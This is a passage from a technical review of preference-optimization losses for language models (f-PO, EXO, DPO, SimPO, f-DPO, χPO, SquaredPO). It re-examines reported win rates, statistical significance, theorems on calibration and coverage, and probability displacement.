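For dialogue, they trained on preference pairs with different values of α. The win rate changed smoothly, approaching EXO's as α went to 0 and DPO's as α went to 1, which matches the formulas. It peaked at α = 0.1, so they used that value for the alpha-divergence when comparing the six divergences. The alpha-divergence did best overall, leading DPO by more than 20 points in some comparisons. The Jeffreys divergence was also competitive.

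Han and colleagues interpret α as moving the policy between mode-seeking and mode-covering behavior. The sweep supports only part of this interpretation, because it measured win rates but not response variety. Changing α at a fixed β also changes how far the optimal policy is from the reference model (see the section on calibration).

The next table compares the final f-PO models with EXO, as judged by GPT-4. All the f-PO runs used α = 0.1, and those with a reward model used four responses per prompt.

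| Method | Trained with | Summaries vs reference (%) | Summaries vs winners (%) | Dialogue vs reference (%) | Dialogue vs winners (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXO | Preference pairs | 83.0 | 55.0 | 73.0 | 51.0 |
| f-PO | Preference pairs | 84.0 | 61.5 | 80.5 | 56.0 |
| EXO | Reward model | 88.5 | 64.0 | 83.5 | 60.0 |
| f-PO | Reward model | 87.5 | 60.0 | 85.0 | 63.5 |

With preference pairs, f-PO beat DPO by 19 to 31 points, which is too much to be chance. Its lead over EXO is much less certain. As in the EXO experiments, GPT-4 judged responses to only 100 prompts per policy, so the standard errors are again as high as five points. Han and colleagues swapped the order of the two responses, which reduces GPT-4's bias toward one position but doesn't add prompts. Averaged over the four columns, f-PO's lead over EXO with preference pairs is five points, or roughly one and a half standard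 errors if the columns are independent. They probably aren't, because the same policy produced the responses in both columns for each task.

A large difference in results is also unlikely because the losses are so similar. As earlier sections showed, f-PO with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.001 has nearly the same loss and optimal margins as EXO, so random variation is a plausible reason for a 7.5-point gap between them on a dialogue test.

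Choosing α may have inflated the apparent lead. Han and colleagues don't mention using a separate set of prompts to choose it. If five values of α were equally good and each win rate had an independent error of five points, the best of the five would on average look almost six points better than it was.

With a reward model, f-PO has no overall lead. Its four differences from EXO are −1, −4, +1.5 and +3.5 points, which average zero. Han and colleagues nevertheless say that f-PO beats EXO by a significant margin in both settings. Part of the disagreement comes from EXO's win rate on summaries against the reference model, which Han and colleagues list as 84.5% and Ji and colleagues report as 88.5%. Han and colleagues took their baselines from Ji and colleagues, and all the others in their table match. A copying error or a change between versions of the EXO paper could explain the difference.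 Even with the lower figure, EXO beats f-PO by four points in the comparison with the preferred summaries.

The runs with a reward model also differ in β. Han and colleagues used β_π = 0.35 and β_r = 0.1, which gives β = 0.035, while EXO's dialogue runs used β = 0.05. The f-PO target therefore multiplies the reward by a factor 1.4 times as large, which could account for some of f-PO's small lead on dialogue.

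### Does the lead over DPO hold up?

The BPO experiments described earlier come closest to an independent check on preference pairs. They also used Pythia-2.8B and GPT-4, but α = 0.1 led DPO by only 3.5 points in comparisons with the preferred responses and 4 points in comparisons with the reference model. In the table from Han and colleagues, the corresponding leads on dialogue were 19 and 22.5 points.

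Most of the change came from the baseline, DPO, which scored 11.5 and 13.5 points higher in the BPO experiments than in the results that Han and colleagues copied, while f-PO scored 4 and 5 points lower. The BPO experiments included harmlessness data and used β = 0.1, whereas the f-PO runs used an exponent of 0.5. Still, such a large improvement suggests that DPO was poorly tuned in the original comparison. Jensen–Shannon also scored slightly above α = 0.1 in the BPO experiments, but the difference was well within sampling error.

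### Benchmarks with the SimPO margin

Han and colleagues also trained two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and compared them with published results for other preference-optimization methods. In these runs they kept the alpha-divergence loss but replaced the DPO margin with the one from *SimPO* (2024):

m = (β/|y_w|)·log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|)·log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ,

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. SimPO's implicit reward is therefore β times the average log-probability per token. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains the motivation, which is that this reward ranks responses in the same order as the likelihood that matters during generation, and DPO's reward often doesn't. The constant γ requires the winner to lead by a certain amount. SimPO also avoids running the reference model during training, although its paper notes that DPO could save as much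 memory by computing the reference model's probabilities separately.

The change of margin gives the policy a different target. Suppose that γ is zero, labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and the loss is −log σ(m). The optimal policy then satisfies

(β/|y|)·log π_θ(y|x) = r(x,y) + C(x).

The formula now includes response length instead of the reference model. If two responses have the same reward but one is twice as long, the longer one's total probability must be the square of the shorter one's. Under π*, by contrast, two responses with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model.

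Han and colleagues describe γ as an approximation to β·(log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)). That difference varies from pair to pair and changes sign if an annotator picks the other response, but γ stays the same, so the policy exaggerates the majority's preference even with DPO's log loss. If 70% of annotators prefer the first response and γ = 1.43, as in one of the Llama-3 runs, the gap between the two SimPO rewards settles where σ(gap) = 0.86 instead of 0.70.

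The experiments used two kinds of starting model. In the Base settings, Han and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on UltraChat conversations and then trained it on UltraFeedback preferences. In the Instruct settings, they started from a publicly released chat model and used the regenerated responses described earlier.

| Setting | α | β | γ | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 0.99 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
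| Mistral-Instruct | 0.925 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3-Base | 0.99 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 0.99 | 2.6 | 1.43 | 10⁻⁶ |

These values of β are larger than in the Pythia runs because the SimPO margin averages over tokens instead of summing over them. The results below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user questions.

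| Setting | AlpacaEval 2: DPO (%) | SimPO (%) | f-PO (%) | Arena-Hard: DPO (%) | SimPO (%) | f-PO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 23.7 | 10.4 | 16.6 | 16.8 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 32.9 | 16.3 | 21.0 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 23.5 | 15.9 | 23.4 | 28.2 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 45.3 | 32.6 | 33.8 | 33.5 |

SimPO accounts for most of f-PO's lead over DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO beats DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points, and f-PO adds another 0.6 to 2.2. If each of the 805 judgments were a simple win or loss, the SimPO and f-PO scores would have standard errors of 1.4 to 1.8 points, so none of f-PO's leads over SimPO is convincing by itself. All four comparisons favor f-PO, but Han and colleagues report its best result over a range of α, which biases the comparisons toward it.

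The largest lead over SimPO is 4.8 points, on Arena-Hard with Llama-3-Base. In the other three settings, the differences on that benchmark are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.3. If the two scores are independent, 4.8 points is about 1.7 standard errors, which is not very surprising for the largest of many comparisons.

On MT-Bench, which scores answers in multi-turn conversations from 1 to 10, the scores of f-PO and SimPO differ by at most 0.2. Han and colleagues say that f-PO has the highest score on 16 of the 20 measures across AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, but in their table it has the highest score on only 15, including several ties on MT-Bench.

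f-PO had a higher average score than SimPO on Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a set of six tests that includes mathematics, reasoning and instruction following. The average rose from 22.7 with SimPO to 24.0 with f-PO for Llama-3-Instruct, and from 16.9 to 18.9 for Mistral-Base. MUSR, a reasoning test, accounted for 40% of the Mistral gain, rising from 8.0 to 12.7. One of the six Llama scores was lower with f-PO.

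### How much of the gain comes from the divergence?

The choice of divergence probably contributed very little to f-PO's gain over SimPO, because SimPO uses DPO's log loss and three of the four f-PO runs used almost the same loss. With α = 0.99 and no smoothing, a pair's gradient weight differs from its weight under the log loss by at most 3% for any margin above −4. The Mistral-Instruct run used α = 0.925, which gives a pair with a margin of −4 about 20% less weight than the log loss does. A 3% difference in a few pairs' weights is unlikely to have caused a 4.8-point gain on Arena-Hard. Different values of β, γ or the learning rate, or chance differences between training runs, are more likely causes.

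Han and colleagues call hyperparameter tuning critical for preference optimization, but they copied SimPO's scores instead of retuning and rerunning it. The SimPO paper notes that a much larger β, such as 10, can improve performance in settings such as Llama-3-Instruct. SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 score also varies with the training data. It was 44.7% in the copied results but 53.7% with newer data in the BPO comparison. The f-PO appendix names a Llama-3 dataset labeled by the reward model ArmoRM, but it doesn't specify whether the copied SimPO score came from the same labels. If the labels differed, the 0.6-point lead on Llama-3-Instruct isn't evidence about the loss.

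The benchmark settings also conflict with the dialogue result, since the best α was close to 1 with Mistral and Llama but 0.1 with Pythia. If reverse-KL-like losses were better in general, small values of α should have worked best on the benchmarks too. The larger models were trained with a different margin and different data, either of which could have changed the best α, and no experiment in the paper separates these effects.

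### Evidence from later work

Independent comparisons of these divergences on preference pairs seem to be rare. Apart from the BPO experiments, which used a model of under three billion parameters, most later evidence comes from papers proposing their own method. For example, *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* applies EXO's pairwise loss to image generators and illustrates it with small models trained on two-dimensional data. On that data, DPO's version is mean-seeking, while the reverse-KL version concentrates on the dominant mode. No published test of the f-PO family seems to use language models much larger than eight billion parameters.

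More recent comparisons come from distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's next-token probabilities. Three papers from 2026 compare forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon in this setting, and they disagree about which is best.

*CRISP* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, to give shorter answers by using the model as its own teacher. With the reverse KL, accuracy stayed close to the original model's, at 95.7% on the MATH-500 mathematics test and 75.0% on the AIME 2024 competition. With the forward KL, accuracy collapsed within about 100 training steps, ending at 5.7% on MATH-500 and 0.4% on AIME 2024, and answers reached or nearly reached the 30,000-token limit. Jensen–Shannon was stable but shortened answers slightly less than the reverse KL.

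The reverse KL also did best in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper on transferring safe behavior from widely used languages to languages with less training data. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on two safety tests.

| Divergence | Qwen3-8B: MultiJail | Qwen3-8B: PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: MultiJail | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: PKU-SafeRLHF |
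|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 12.8 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 10.9 | 8.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Reverse KL | 10.0 | 7.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The order is the same in every column, but the differences are small. The forward KL did not collapse, although it did in CRISP.

*Teaching the Way, Not the Answer* (2026) reached a different conclusion, choosing Jensen–Shannon for models that answer questions about images. In its experiments, the teacher sees helpful information that the student doesn't. The reverse KL produced large gradients early in training, and the reward soon deteriorated. Training with the forward KL was steadier but improved the reward less. The paper argues that the forward KL may push the student to copy details that make sense only with the teacher's extra information.

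In all three papers, the student's next-token probabilities can be compared directly with the teacher's. None of them uses the hard labels or two-response comparisons that shape the f-PO losses, so their results can't show which of those losses is best.

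## Does the choice of divergence keep the policy close to the reference model?

The f-PO losses bring the policy closer to the target π*, but they never measure its distance from the reference model π_ref, which the original objective J penalizes. They control that distance only indirectly, because β determines how far π* lies from π_ref and training moves the policy toward π* on the responses in the dataset. (As before, calculations that name no source are this report's own.)

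Getting closer to π* doesn't help if the reward that defines π* is wrong. In the three-response example, suppose the learned reward for response 3 is 2 but its true reward is 0. The average true reward is 0.30 for the reference model, 0.29 for the target with β = 1, and 0.16 for the target with β = 0.5. The learned reward keeps rising while the true quality falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

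### The penalty inside the loss

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (GPO) studies losses of the form ℓ(m), where m is the DPO margin and ℓ slopes downward at zero. (The paper writes f for this function, but it is not the generator of an f-divergence.) At the start of training every margin is zero, so a Taylor expansion describes the early steps:

ℓ(m) ≈ ℓ(0) + ℓ′(0)·m + ½·ℓ″(0)·m².

The linear term rewards higher margins, while the quadratic term holds the policy near π_ref by penalizing margins of either sign. Early in training, every smooth loss of this kind therefore behaves like IPO (the squared loss) with β multiplied by ℓ″(0)/|ℓ′(0)|. The next table gives this ratio for the paper's six losses.

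| Loss | ℓ(m) | Ratio | Effect on large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−m)) | 0.5 | Keeps raising them, ever more weakly |
| Squared (IPO) | (m − 1)² | 1 | Lowers them toward 1 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − m) | 0 | None above 1 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − m)² | 1 | None above 1 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | 1 | Keeps raising them, ever more weakly |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^m)² | 0.5 | Keeps raising them, ever more weakly |

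The paper describes all six losses as convex, but the Savage loss is convex only for margins m above −0.69 and levels off at 1 when m is very negative.

The same calculation for the f-PO losses gives a ratio of α/2 for α-PO and 0.30 for Jensen–Shannon, both without smoothing, and 0.14 for EXO with ε = 0.001. α-PO therefore starts out like DPO with β multiplied by α, which agrees with its optimum under hard labels. At the same β, EXO initially restrains the policy less than a third as much as DPO does.

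This quadratic penalty resembles the KL penalty in J but applies to different responses. Let d = m/β be the difference between two responses' log ratios of policy to reference model. If both responses are fresh samples from the current policy, the average gradient of ¼·d², with the samples held fixed, equals the gradient of KL(π_θ‖π_ref). (The paper mistakenly has ½ instead of ¼, which doesn't affect its argument.) An offline loss applies the squared penalty to responses in the dataset, so it can fail to penalize a change in the policy's other responses.

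For example, suppose the dataset contains only responses 1 and 2. A policy of (0.05, 0.03, 0.92) keeps their probabilities in the reference model's 5-to-3 ratio, so the offline penalty is zero, but the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 1.22.

### Unanimous labels

DPO's optimal margin on a pair is the log odds of the labels, so it is infinite if every label favors the same response. If a model is flexible enough to fit each label separately, its optimal margin is infinite on every pair that has a single label. *Generalized Preference Optimization* compares this to logistic regression on linearly separable classes, where the coefficients grow without limit.

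The KL penalty doesn't prevent this. By a theorem in the paper, the policy that minimizes one of these losses is also the optimal KL-regularized policy for a reward function that minimizes the same loss. With unanimous labels, minimizing the log loss makes the reward gap infinite, so the penalty is too weak to offset it at any finite β.

The paper illustrates this with three responses, a uniform reference model and three unanimous labels: 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 1 beats 3. At β = 1, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses drive the policy toward always giving response 1. The squared loss is minimized when the policy gives the three responses probabilities of about 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses also avoid collapse onto response 1, as does label smoothing, which gives the f-PO losses a finite stopping margin.

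In a run of limited length, a larger β still keeps the policy closer to the reference model, even though the eventual optimum is the same. The weight DPO's gradient gives a pair falls below 1% of its maximum by the time the margin reaches 5. Reaching that margin requires the odds between the two responses to change by a factor of 148 at β = 1, but only 1.6 at β = 10.

### How the six losses drift in practice

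*Generalized Preference Optimization* tracked the offline penalty and the KL divergence while training T5 models to summarize text. The two rose together when β was large and the policy stayed near its starting point, but this correlation broke down when β was small and the policy moved quickly. Even where the two were well correlated, the KL values were ten times as large as the penalty, ranging from about 0.3 to 32 compared with 0.03 to 3.2. The paper describes this as the KL divergence varying by an order of magnitude more, but both ranges span a factor of 100, so the relative variation was the same.

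A second experiment tested overoptimization directly. The researchers used an 11-billion-parameter preference model both to relabel the summarization data and to evaluate the trained policies, so its preferences were the ground truth by construction. They trained policies with each of the six losses for 20,000 steps over a wide range of β. As the KL divergence from the starting model grew, the win rate first rose and then fell. The peak win rate was about the same for all six losses and occurred at about the same KL divergence.

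The six losses reached similar peaks, but at different values of β. The squared and truncated quadratic losses did best at β ≈ 1, and most of the others at β ≈ 10. The local expansion doesn't fully predict this, because the exponential loss has the same ratio as the squared loss but performed more like the logistic loss. Behavior at large margins seems to matter more. In a further test on the original human labels, with Google's language model PaLM-2 judging 2,000 summaries, all six losses again reached similar peaks, this time with β between 0.1 and 1.

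These results reinforce the earlier warning about comparing losses at equal β. However, the experiments didn't include EXO or the other f-PO losses. The paper also reports most of its results as plots of many checkpoints, without a statistical test.

### Changing the penalty itself

A different way to control the distance from the reference model is to change how J measures it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, replace KL(π_θ‖π_ref) with a general f-divergence, so the policy maximizes

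E[r(x,y)] − β·D_f(π_θ‖π_ref).

Write u for the ratio π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the objective, so r − β·f′(u) must have the same value for every response. That common value cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, just as log Z(x) does in DPO, and the result is the f-DPO loss:

−log σ(β·f′(u_w) − β·f′(u_l)).

The derivation works only if f′(u) falls to −∞ as u approaches zero. Otherwise, the best policy may give some responses zero probability, and the equation for the reward fails at those responses. Total variation and the χ²-divergence don't meet this condition.

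f-DPO and f-PO use many of the same generators but are different methods. With the Jensen–Shannon generator, f-PO keeps DPO's log ratios and changes the loss applied to the margin. Its intended target is still π*. f-DPO keeps the log loss and replaces log u with log(2u/(1 + u)), which changes the target. Because it keeps the log loss, f-DPO also avoids the distortion that hard labels cause in f-PO.

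The next table shows the optimal policy for several penalties in the three-response example with β = 1. The last two rows belong to methods described below.

| Penalty | f′(u), up to a constant | Optimal policy | Expected reward | KL(π_θ‖π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π_θ‖π_ref), as in DPO | log u | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| KL(π_ref‖π_θ) | −1/u | 0.21, 0.22, 0.57 | 1.35 | 0.34 |
| Alpha, α = 0.5 | −2/√u | 0.20, 0.25, 0.56 | 1.36 | 0.34 |
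| Jensen–Shannon | log(2u/(1 + u)) | 0.06, 0.13, 0.81 | 1.75 | 0.90 |
| χ² plus KL (χPO) | u + log u | 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 1.01 | 0.08 |
| ½(log u)² generator (SquaredPO) | (log u)/u | 0.23, 0.20, 0.57 | 1.34 | 0.33 |

The Jensen–Shannon policy moves furthest mainly because its penalty is only half as strong as KL's for small changes.

### f-DPO's results on reward and diversity

Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 large to write positive movie reviews, comparing f-DPO with PPO under the same penalties. f-DPO reached a higher reward at a given divergence, even though PPO had access to the true reward. PPO did worse partly because it was unstable. When the penalty was part of the reward, KL(π_ref‖π_θ) and Jensen–Shannon produced much larger swings than the usual KL, which made the value function hard to learn. Moving the penalty into a separate loss term helped, but PPO still did worse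 than f-DPO.

They then trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data and sampled 25 responses to each test prompt. Accuracy is how often the model ranks the preferred response in a pair first. Distinct-2 is the proportion of two-word sequences that are unique. A higher Distinct-2 means more variety, while a higher Self-BLEU means less.

| Penalty | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
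|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π_θ‖π_ref) | 67.2 | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8 | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| Alpha, α = 0.3 | 59.8 | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| Alpha, α = 0.5 | 61.7 | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| Alpha, α = 0.7 | 57.4 | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| KL(π_ref‖π_θ) | 54.3 | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

DPO's usual penalty, KL(π_θ‖π_ref), gave the highest accuracy and the least variety, while KL(π_ref‖π_θ) gave the lowest accuracy and the most variety. Every accuracy is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests 256 test pairs and a standard error of about three points. If so, DPO's usual penalty beat Jensen–Shannon by a single pair, but the 13-point gap between the two KL penalties is too large to be chance.

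Some models may produce more varied output because they learned less. An accuracy of 54% is barely above guessing. With β = 0.1 and the winner's log-probability unchanged, the loser's log-probability must fall by 50 for a pair to reach a margin of 5 under DPO, but only by 3.9 with a penalty of KL(π_ref‖π_θ). Training on a pair can therefore stop after a much smaller change with the alternative penalties, and the table doesn't compare the models at equal distance from π_ref.

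Ranking the models by accuracy also gave a different order from GPT-4's ranking of their responses on MT-Bench. GPT-4 ranked the Jensen–Shannon model above both the standard DPO model and the alpha-divergence model, and the alpha-divergence model slightly above the KL(π_ref‖π_θ) model. It rated f-DPO's responses as comparable to or better than PPO's. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so small differences are unreliable.

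### Does staying close preserve the model's calibration?

Fine-tuning can also affect whether a model's confidence in its own answers matches their accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this by collecting answers given with the same confidence and averaging the gap between that confidence and the fraction that are correct. Wang and colleagues state a theorem that a small divergence between two policies limits the difference in their ECE. For KL, the bound is

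ECE(θ₁) − ECE(θ₂) ≤ E[2·√(2·KL(π_θ₁‖π_θ₂))].

If the reference model is well calibrated, a fine-tuned policy that stays close to it should be nearly as well calibrated.

The theorem is false for ECE as the paper defines it. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and a model gives each half the time. Its confidence is always 50% and it is right half the time, so its ECE is zero. A second model gives the correct answer 51% of the time. Its confidence is 51% when it gives that answer, which is always right, and 49% when it gives the other, which is always wrong, so its ECE is 0.49. The KL divergence between the models is only 0.0002, so under the theorem their ECEs could differ by at most 0.04.

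The proof is wrong because it measures the error separately for each question and answer before averaging. ECE first pools answers with equal confidence, which lets errors in opposite directions cancel. The theorem does hold for the unpooled error, which is 0.50 and 0.49 for the two models. But even then, the bound is uninformative when the KL divergence exceeds 0.125, because the bound is then above 1, the largest possible error. KL divergences between policies over whole responses easily exceed 0.125.

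Wang and colleagues' measurements are more useful than the theorem. They trained Pythia-2.8B with β at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 and treated each preference pair as a two-way choice, normalizing the model's probabilities for the two responses. Calibration error grew during training under every penalty they tried, and a larger β limited the growth. This is consistent with the idea that drift from the reference model harms calibration, but it doesn't show that one divergence protects calibration better than another at the same distance from the reference.

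### Is the KL penalty too weak?

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that a KL penalty can't prevent overoptimization when training relies on a fixed dataset. They start from how reward errors spread. Suppose that a reward model has a mean squared error of e² on responses from π_ref. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average absolute error on responses from another policy π is at most

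√(C·e²), where C = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

The coverage coefficient C is 1 for the reference model and grows as π puts more probability on responses that the reference model rarely gives. It equals 1 plus twice the χ²-divergence, which Huang and colleagues define as ½·E_{π_ref}[(u − 1)²]. Penalizing this divergence therefore lowers a policy's score more when its reward estimate could be further off, an approach theorists call pessimism.

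KL can stay small while the coverage coefficient C becomes very large. If a policy gives 10% of its probability to a response that the reference model produces once in a million samples, and otherwise follows the reference model, KL(π_θ‖π_ref) is about 1.06 but C is about 10,000.

χPO is f-DPO with the sum of a χ² penalty and a KL penalty. It includes the KL penalty because χ² alone fails the condition at u = 0. The loss replaces DPO's log u with u + log u and clips the resulting margin to ±2R, where R is the largest possible reward. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy can't raise any response's probability by a factor of more than 1 + R/β relative to the reference model. With a KL penalty alone, the factor can be as large as e^(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

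The main theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy whose coverage coefficient is C. With a suitable β, the trained policy's expected reward falls short of the other's by at most a constant times

V·e^(2R)·√(C·log(|Π|/δ)/n).

Here n is the number of preference pairs, |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and V bounds the differences between implicit rewards. Because C is specific to one comparison policy, χPO does nearly as well as any good policy that the data cover adequately, even if the model could also represent policies that the data cover badly. The corresponding guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy the model can represent.

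### A safe response and a rare one

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible responses. The reference model gives a safe response half the time, each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of pairs in the data, and a poor response the rest of the time. The safe response has a reward of ½. One of the rare responses has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which. Neither rare response appears in the data with a probability of roughly 14%, and the reward model may then favor the wrong one.

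DPO and χPO start from the same mistaken reward and differ only in how much that reward shifts the policy. If n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, DPO puts 96% of its probability on the bad rare response, while χPO puts 0.5% there and over 99% on the safe response.

DPO's failure at β = 0.05 in this example is partly due to the choice of β. At β = 0.145, DPO gives the safe response 94% of the time, and its expected reward is about 0.03 below the safe response's. χPO still does better, with a shortfall of about 0.003. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to extend their negative result for DPO to every value of β.

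The guarantee for χPO depends on several conditions:

- The reference model must have generated both responses in every pair, and the labels must follow the Bradley–Terry model with bounded rewards. For general preferences, Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a guarantee that depends on the coverage of a single policy.
- The model must be able to represent the best policy under the combined penalty, and training must find the best fit to the data.
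- Choosing the ideal β requires knowing C for the comparison policy. With a β chosen without that knowledge, the bound grows in proportion to C instead of √C.
- The factor e^(2R) comes from the Bradley–Terry model and is large for all but small rewards. At R = 5 it is about 22,000, so a realistic dataset may give no useful bound.

### Why preferred responses lose probability

DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, a problem earlier sections discussed in connection with NCA and Cal-DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) calls this probability displacement and traces it to a gap in the f-DPO derivation. The same loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset, leaving all others unrestrained.

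In the three-response example, suppose the dataset contains only responses 1 and 2. With β = 1 and a KL-type penalty restricted to those two responses, the optimal policy is (0.02, 0.04, 0.93), while the ordinary target is (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). Both policies have the same margin between responses 1 and 2, so they have the same DPO loss, even though the first puts 0.93 of its probability on response 3, which no annotator saw.

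This result applies to every f-DPO loss, including χPO's. The theorem for χPO avoids the problem by assuming that implicit rewards are bounded for all responses, including those absent from the data. Clipping the loss doesn't enforce this assumption, because it affects only the pairs in the dataset.

Pipano and colleagues then look for generators that resist displacement. For the objective with the restricted penalty, they assume that some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as any inside it. If the generator has its minimum at some c ≤ 1, every optimal policy then gives each response in the dataset at most c times its reference probability. For DPO's generator, u·log u, c is 0.37, and for χPO's it is 0.57. They conclude that a good generator should have its minimum at 1 or higher and choose ½·(log u)², whose minimum is at 1. This generator is not convex, but they show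 that the f-DPO derivation doesn't need convexity.

The criterion can give opposite results for the same loss. Adding a multiple of u − 1 to a generator leaves the full divergence unchanged and adds a constant to f′, which cancels in the f-DPO loss. DPO's loss therefore comes from u·log u − u + 1, whose minimum is at 1, as well as from u·log u. The criterion classifies DPO as prone to displacement with u·log u and resistant with u·log u − u + 1, although training is identical. Pipano and colleagues say that their condition is necessary but not proven sufficient. Because the condition isn't a property of the loss, it can't explain why one loss causes less displacement than another.

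The gradient explains this better. The resulting method, SquaredPO, uses (log u)/u where DPO uses log u, which is equivalent to dividing β by u. If a winner's probability falls to e^(−2), or 14%, of its reference value, SquaredPO pushes it back up 22 times as strongly as DPO would at the same margin. Pipano and colleagues also make this argument.

Because (log u)/u peaks at u = e and then declines, SquaredPO also pushes responses the wrong way once they exceed about 2.7 times their reference probability, lowering winners and raising losers. A 100-token response reaches that level when its tokens' probabilities rise by an average of about 1%.

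### SquaredPO, χPO and DPO compared

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summarization pairs for four epochs with each method, using LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights. GPT-4 compared each trained model's outputs with the starting model's on 512 validation examples.

| Epochs | SquaredPO win rate (%) | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 51.8 |
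| 2 | 50.6 | 48.9 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 48.3 | 34.7 |

DPO deteriorated sharply with longer training, χPO declined slightly, and SquaredPO held steady. But no method improved much on the starting model, so SquaredPO may have held steady partly because it changed the model less. After one epoch, the three methods scored almost the same on general benchmarks, with length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 between 29.2% and 29.6%.

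Displacement followed the same pattern, with winners still losing probability on average under SquaredPO, but much less than under DPO. Of the winners whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.6% lost more probability in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. In a second setting, with Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct and UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.6% and 1.6%.

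The comparison is hard to interpret because all three methods used β = 0.01, a common setting for DPO. To reach a margin of 5 at that β, DPO needs a difference of 500 between the two responses' log ratios. SquaredPO reaches the same margin if the rejected response's log-probability falls by 4.7 and the preferred response's stays the same, while χPO reaches it if the preferred response's rises by 6.2 and the rejected response's stays the same. DPO's updates therefore stay large long after the other methods' updates could have become small.

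Pipano and colleagues didn't compare SquaredPO with DPO at a larger β. In the GPO experiments, DPO with β = 0.01 also drifted far from its starting point and lost quality, while larger values limited the drift. Pipano and colleagues point out that tuning SquaredPO, which they didn't do, might improve its first-epoch result, but they didn't tune DPO for longer training either. Their summaries came from an existing dataset and not from Llama 3, so the test also doesn't meet the conditions of χPO's guarantee.
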